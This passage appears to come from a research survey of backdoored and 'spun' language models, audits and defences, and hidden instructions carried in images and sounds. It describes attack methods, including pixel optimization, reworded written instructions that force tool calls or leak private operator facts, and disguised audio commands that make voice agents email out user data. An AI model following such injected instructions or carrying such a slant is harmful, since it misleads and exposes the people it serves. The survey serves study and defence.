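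Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the test on three models, each with a different meta-task but the same trigger, "Twitter". The candidate triggers were 40 company names from the Fortune 500 list. The test flagged all three models and identified "Twitter" as the trigger. "Facebook" also scored high, probably because the models treat the two names as similar, so a high index does not always identify the exact trigger.

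"Twitter" was a favourable case because it was among the triggers with the largest gains in positive sentiment. The trial included none of the weaker triggers. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for clean models, but we can estimate one roughly by assuming that the average distances for a clean model follow a bell curve and that the names are independent. Any one name would then exceed the threshold of 2.24 about 1.25% of the time, so with 40 names, roughly 40% of clean models would have at least one above it. An index of 25 would still be strong evidence of spin, but an index of 2.5 would be a reason to look at the summaries.

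The test's main limitation is that it can only find triggers on the list. A longer list also takes more computation. Checking 40 names on the 11,332 test articles in XSum requires about 453,000 extra summaries. A newspaper could still check the politicians and companies it covers most, which are also the names an attacker would be most likely to choose.

### Comparing a model with its peers

The name test suits a summarizer because the rest of the article stays the same. It suits a chatbot less well, since the right answer to a question about one politician is usually wrong for another. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) instead compare different models' answers to the same question. Their audit, RAVEN, looks for a model that always gives one answer when most other models give a different one.

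The auditor asks each model the same question six times. A language model then groups answers that mean the same thing, and the audit computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is 0 if all six answers agree and 0.45 if only five do. The audit requires entropy of at most 0.3, so all six must agree. At least 60% of the other models must also disagree with that answer, which means at least three of the four in this study. A suspicion score from 0 to 100 combines the two measures, weighting consistency at 0.4 and disagreement at 0.6.

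Min and colleagues tested the audit on models with a known slant. They trained four chat models on 100 negative answers about a public figure, mixed with 100 ordinary answers on other subjects. Afterwards, 73% to 88% of the models' answers about him were negative. The audit flagged 71.4% to 100% of the questions about him, depending on the model, while suspicion scores for untampered versions stayed low.

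Min and colleagues also audited five ordinary models, including GPT-4o, with 360 questions on 12 sensitive topics. They flagged 14 of the 1,800 combinations of model and question, across nine topics. In the flagged answers, Mistral-7B denied that there are any valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines, and GPT-4o answered that a moderate climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings. Neither answer suggests an attack, and they present a flag as a reason for human review, not as proof of a backdoor.

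The audit needs several comparable models and a list of topics, just as the name test needs a list of names. It treats a slant that most of the models share as background. Because it looks for complete agreement, it is better at detecting a fixed stance than the partial slant of the 2022 summarizers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone who has a model's weights can try to remove a backdoor without knowing what triggers it. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) does this by training the model a little further. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and passes a revised list to the next. In a clean model these lists change smoothly from layer to layer. When the researchers gave a backdoored model its trigger, the lists changed abruptly.

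CROW trains the model to keep the changes between layers smooth. For each clean example, it shifts the word embeddings slightly in the direction that most disrupts the agreement between neighbouring layers, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. It then adjusts the weights to restore that agreement while the model still predicts the text well. This takes 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one data-center graphics card, and does not require a clean copy of the model.

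Most of the tests used conspicuous backdoors, such as one that made the model answer with an insult when the prompt contained the made-up word "BadMagic". Two were closer to spin, using Joe Biden as a semantic trigger for negative sentiment. In one, CROW cut the attack's success rate from 89.10% to 3.52%. In the other, which used virtual prompt injection, the rate fell from 38.09% to 0.58%. The models' helpfulness scores rose slightly.

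Das and colleagues got a very different result with the same software and settings. Across their three subjects, the negativity of models poisoned by virtual prompt injection averaged 0.37 before CROW and 0.39 after. For Joe Biden, with 5% of the training data slanted, negativity fell only from 0.45 to 0.40, far above the clean model's 0.13. CROW also lowered the average MMLU score from 46% to 40%. It did remove the slant from models trained on Llama-2's own answers, in one case lowering negativity from 0.58 to 0.10. But that model's MMLU score dropped to 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

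The two groups trained their backdoored models differently and measured success differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Given that disagreement, a user should not rely on CROW alone but measure the slant again after running it, which is possible only with some prior idea of the subject being slanted.

Das and colleagues had more success with CleanGen, an earlier defence that runs while the model generates text. It compares the suspect model's probability for each word with that of a second, clean model, and uses the clean model's word where the suspect model's probability is far higher. This reduced the negativity from virtual prompt injection to about 0.14 and left the MMLU score at 46%. The clean model they used was the original Llama-2 from before the tampering, and anyone who had that model could use it instead of the suspect one. Running two models also doubles the computation.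 Min and colleagues tested CleanGen on backdoors that make a model refuse requests, which are not a form of slant, and found that the attacks still succeeded 11% to 67% of the time.

### Measuring how much poison a pipeline tolerates

An engineer who trains on data from many contributors can also prepare for an attack. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) measures how much poisoned data a training pipeline can tolerate before the model learns a backdoor, then looks for training settings that raise that amount.

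Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the critical amount of poisoned data the resistance point. A backdoor works more often as the share of poisoned examples grows, and the resistance point is roughly the share at which the backdoor's accuracy is halfway between its lowest and highest values. The engineer doesn't know which backdoor an attacker would choose, so he tests an artificial one that is easier to learn than any realistic one. It pairs a random pattern covering 5% of each input with a fixed label. A real attacker would have no use for such a large trigger, since an adversarial example could have the same effect. Realistic backdoors have smaller or more complex triggers, so they should need more poisoned examples.

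On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, the resistance point was 0.006%, or three images.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov raise the resistance point by extending a search that engineers already do. Engineers usually train many versions of a model with different settings, such as the size of each training step, and keep the most accurate. Mithridates poisons the training data with the artificial pattern at twice the resistance point and searches for settings that keep accuracy high while preventing the model from learning the pattern. The options include adding random noise to the labels or the gradients, which makes a model learn less from a few unusual examples. The researchers trained 360 models for each task. Unlike many other defences, this one doesn't require engineers to rebuild the pipeline.

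For CIFAR-10, the resistance point rose from three images to 16, and accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5%. Across five datasets, resistance rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. With the same settings, four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 required 2.7 to 3.7 times as much poison as before.

Sixteen images out of 50,000 is still very few, so the method makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Larger gains quickly become impractical, since a hundredfold increase in resistance lowered accuracy to 46.9%. The settings also hurt the model's performance on rare but legitimate examples, because it learns less from any small group. When the researchers removed 90% of the cat pictures from the training data, the more resistant settings made the model worse at recognizing cats. The measurement may be most useful for deciding how much data to accept from any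 one contributor.

Mithridates assumes that the training code is not malicious, which the signed computational graph is meant to check. It does not cover a spin that arrives inside a downloaded model. Poisoned data, which it does address, produced the most spin in the 2022 experiments. But all five tasks used to test Mithridates were classification tasks, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not measure how much poisoned data it takes to spin a model that writes text.

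## Steering a model through images and sounds

An attacker can also slant a model's output by altering its input instead of the model itself, so a newspaper could check its summarizer, find no backdoor and still publish slanted text. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov turned to this problem after their work on spinning. In their attack, the attacker alters a picture or recording that an innocent user later gives to the model.

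This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an innocent user gives to a model. The model receives the user's request and the content together, and it can follow instructions in the content as if they were the user's. Someone may notice a readable sentence hidden in a web page, but a picture or a sound can carry an instruction that nobody can see or hear. Even a chatbot with no internet access is exposed, since its user may upload a picture received by email.

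### How a picture reaches a language model

Language models calculate with embeddings, so a picture has to be turned into embeddings first. *Unbridled Icarus* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns the picture into numbers that represent its content and a projector converts these into the same form as word embeddings. The language model then processes them along with the embeddings of the user's words. Models handle sounds the same way, but with a different encoder.

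An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, whereas editing text means swapping whole characters or words. If he has the model's weights, he can also compute a gradient from the model's answer back to every pixel. Attackers make adversarial examples the same way, but here the goal is a whole text instead of a wrong label.

### Forcing a sentence into the first reply

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) tried hiding instructions in images and sounds given to two open models, LLaVA, which accepts images, and PandaGPT, which also accepts sounds. Writing the instruction in the picture or speaking it in the recording did not work on either model. So they chose a text they wanted the model to produce and adjusted the pixels or the sound until the model gave each successive token of that text a high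 probability. An attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so he has to prepare for likely questions, such as a request to describe the image.

In a targeted-output attack, the attacker only wants the model to output a chosen text. One altered sound clip made PandaGPT print a phishing message. In dialog poisoning, the attacker makes the model's first reply a promise to follow some instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. A chatbot processes the earlier conversation again before each new reply, so the promise also affects its later answers. In the examples, the models could still discuss what was in the picture.

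The paper gives a few sample conversations but no success rates. It describes them as proofs of concept and warns that they may not be fully reproducible, because the models' replies are partly random. The method also sets no limit on how much the pictures and sounds can be changed. The biggest weakness for a real attacker is that the user sees the instruction in the first reply.

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the encoder alone. Some encoders place pictures, sounds and texts in one shared space, where a photograph of a dog lies near the word "dog" and near a recording of barking. An adversarial illusion is a picture or sound altered so that its embedding, its position in that space, lies near that of something unrelated. When the researchers changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, the encoder ImageBind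 matched all 100 test pictures to labels the researchers had chosen at random. The altered pictures were closer to those labels than real pictures are to their correct ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 against 0.29. After many trial queries, the attack also worked on 42% of pictures against Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder whose weights are secret.

Any program that relies on the encoder makes the same mistake, even if the attacker doesn't know about that program. But an illusion makes the model misidentify the picture, and a user who asks about a dog and reads about something else will probably notice. A propagandist needs the model to identify the picture correctly but describe it with a slant.

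### Meta-instructions

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov co-wrote, showed how to steer a model with a meta-instruction, a hidden change to an image that makes the model answer questions about the image with a chosen slant. In one example, LLaVA describes the same share-price chart favourably or unfavourably, depending on which meta-instruction the image contains.

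The answer must suit the user's question about the picture and also have the property the attacker wants. These requirements correspond to the main task and the meta-task in model spinning. The paper calls meta-instructions the "inference-time equivalent" of that attack, meaning that they work while someone is using a finished model. There is no trigger, and the slant affects any question about the altered picture but no questions about other pictures, so testing the model alone would find nothing.

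The method builds on soft prompts, which are embeddings that engineers adjust directly by gradient descent until the model behaves as they want. These embeddings needn't correspond to any words. An attacker normally can't use a soft prompt, because a chatbot accepts text and files but not embeddings. But the encoder turns a picture's pixels into embeddings, so an attacker can use a picture to supply them indirectly.

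To prepare the attack, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each picture and answer them with the desired slant. They then searched for a change δ to the pixels:

minimize loss(model(question, picture + δ), slanted answer), with every value in δ between −32 and 32

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and each could change by at most 32 in either direction, so a value of 120 could end up anywhere from 88 to 152. After each small step, the program moved any value that had passed the limit back to it. The search took 2,000 steps, or between one and three and a half hours per picture on one or two graphics cards. The 2023 attack aimed at one fixed sentence, whereas this one aims at different answers that all fit the picture and share the same slant.

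The experiment used 15 photographs and three open models. For each picture, the researchers used 40 questions in the search and kept 60 for testing. Three of the twelve objectives (neutral, formal and English answers) describe what the models mostly did anyway, so the table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for the other nine. Each cell gives the share of answers with the desired property for the original and the altered picture. The figure in brackets is for the original picture with a written instruction in the question, which a real attacker could not add.

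| Objective | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18% → 44% (61%) | 13% → 41% (68%) | 11% → 43% (36%) |
| Negative | 16% → 33% (16%) | 3% → 5% (25%) | 26% → 18% (2%) |
| Republican slant | 0% → 45% (22%) | 0% → 18% (27%) | 0% → 27% (13%) |
| Democratic slant | 0% → 38% (15%) | 0% → 15% (37%) | 0% → 37% (10%) |
| Informal | 1% → 18% (60%) | 2% → 36% (2%) | 7% → 21% (99%) |
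| Spanish | 0% → 80% (79%) | 0% → 21% (1%) | 0% → 37% (1%) |
| French | 0% → 79% (77%) | 0% → 31% (8%) | 0% → 36% (5%) |
| Advertising | 0% → 51% (36%) | 0% → 33% (9%) | 0% → 49% (1%) |
| Malicious link | 0% → 22% (11%) | 0% → 25% (9%) | 0% → 31% (1%) |

Positive and political slants worked on all three models, but always in fewer than half of the answers. Negative slant worked only on MiniGPT-4. It had little effect on LLaVA, and on InstructBLIP the altered pictures produced fewer negative answers than the originals. The paper describes the results for all twelve objectives as comparable to those of written instructions, which overstates several of them, such as informal answers from InstructBLIP.

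In other cases, the altered picture worked much better than the written instruction. LLaVA almost never answered in Spanish when told to, but did so for 21% of the questions about altered pictures. The researchers suspect that training on image descriptions had suppressed some of the underlying language model's abilities, and that the altered pictures restored them. The models tested were poor at following instructions, so the written instruction would probably work better than the altered picture on a current model.

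The measurement of sentiment is sounder than in the spinning experiments. A classifier checked the slanted answers that ChatGPT wrote and later scored the results, but the search never used its score, so the pictures could not be optimized to exploit the classifier directly. ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the question and the picture, but it was not asked whether they were true.

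### Visibility and transfer

The main experiments allowed fairly large changes to the picture. Smaller changes are harder to notice but slant the answers less, so an attacker has to trade strength for concealment. On MiniGPT-4, halving the limit to 16 reduced positive answers from 44% to 26%, not far above the 18% for untouched pictures. When the limit applied instead to the total change across the picture, 25% of answers were positive at a level that earlier research had found harder for people to notice, and 83% were positive at four times that level.

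The attacker also needs the weights of some model to run the search, and the victim may use a different one. Zhang and colleagues tested pictures made for one version of MiniGPT-4 on five other models. Positive answers rose by 17 to 34 points on the four open models. On GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the test, positive answers fell from 28% to 23%, negative answers rose from 5% to 6%, and neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%. Even the successful transfers may be better than an attacker could expect, because the researchers saved ten versions of each altered picture and reported the one that worked best.

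### Filtering the picture

A simple defence is to alter each picture slightly before the model receives it, to try to destroy the hidden change. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, reduced positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 23% and negative ones from 33% to 10%. DiffPure, which adds noise and then has an image generator remove it, did about as well.

The paper's text states that a third filter, which adds random (Gaussian) noise, gave similar results and that all three filters block the basic attack, but its table contradicts this. With Gaussian noise, 66% of the answers were positive, more than without a filter, and 32% were negative, almost the same as without one. The 66% could be a typing error, but the 32% shows no protection either.

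An attacker who expects a filter can prepare for it. When Zhang and colleagues confined the change to a visible patch, 52% of answers were still positive after JPEG compression, but only 25% after DiffPure. Illusions can survive JPEG compression without a visible patch. Compression cut their success rate against ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but Zhang, Jha and colleagues raised it to 88% by including an approximation of JPEG in their search.

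Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, propose a stronger filter against illusions. A network compresses the picture and redraws it ten times with small random differences, and the system takes a majority vote. In their main test, another program generated new pictures from ImageBind's embeddings. Without the filter, 62% of these matched the attacker's label, and with it none did. JPEG compression also reduced this figure to zero, but only 25% of the new pictures then matched the correct label, compared with 43% with the filter.

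They also let the attacker include the redrawing network in his search, and no attempt succeeded within 3,000 steps. The original illusion attack ran for 7,500 steps, so an attacker who searched for longer might do better. The defence has been tried on only one encoder and not against meta-instructions, which leave the picture's content the same and change only the tone of the answer.

### Pictures against commercial models

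As with GPT-4o, these attacks have mostly failed against other commercial models. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 100 document images, each paired with an ordinary question about its content. The attacker's goal was to make the model either reveal a private fact from its operator's instructions or call a software tool with exactly the right arguments. Two methods that optimize pixels on open models never succeeded, even with no limit on how much they could change the image. A third succeeded at most 10% of the time.

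Written instructions in the picture worked far better. The researchers added a line at the top telling the model how to begin its reply, and another language model reworded it up to 1,600 times per picture until it worked. This produced the tool call in 47% of cases on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and revealed the private fact in at least 90% on all three. When the researchers reused the finished line with a different picture and question, the tool-call rate fell to 30% on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. In 2023, LLaVA and PandaGPT had been safe from written instructions because they could hardly read text in images. Models that read such text well no longer have that protection, and *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of assistants in wearable devices, found that larger models were generally easier to attack this way.

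Chen, Tsai and colleagues write that self-interpreting images were not effective against leading commercial models, but they did not run that attack themselves. An exact tool call is also much harder to produce than a change of tone, since one wrong character can spoil it. Their zero success rates on tool calls are therefore weak evidence that a hidden slant would fail too. The GPT-4o test is still better evidence, though it was small and used an old model.

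### Sounds against voice assistants

Hidden changes have worked better in sound. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) name the 2023 paper as the only earlier study of this threat. Like dialog poisoning, their attack makes the model state an instruction in its own reply and then act on it. They disguise the change as the natural echo of a room. For each 15-second clip, they searched for a change using 100 user requests, then tested the altered clip with 100 others. On 13 open models, average success ranged from 79% to 96% depending on the kind of misbehaviour, which included spreading false information and misusing tools.

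Searching for these clips requires access to a model's weights, yet the clips also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure download files and email out a user's information. Both companies publish the weights of closely related models, which an attacker can use to prepare the clips. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects it less when the weights of a similar model are public.

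In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who has no access to the model's weights and plays a spoken command while the user is talking to an assistant. The attacker disguises the command, for example as ultrasound, noise or speech in a foreign language. In a simulated environment, the ten disguises succeeded on average 69.1% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 49.6% against GPT-4o's audio version. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 27%, but it also completed only 42% of ordinary requests when nobody was attacking, so it probably resisted partly because it understood commands poorly.

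The researchers also attacked a real phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, in front of 20 volunteers from their laboratory. Inaudible commands worked about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. When the commands were disguised in other ways, the volunteers often heard something odd but did not understand it.

Their defence separates overlapping voices and blocks the request if a second speaker seems to be giving a command. It cut the success rate of one high-frequency attack from 71% to 2%, but an ultrasonic attack still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 82%. It also raised false alarms on 14% of harmless requests in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting. An attacker who clones the user's voice might get past it, and a clip altered to sound like an echo contains no second speaker to detect.
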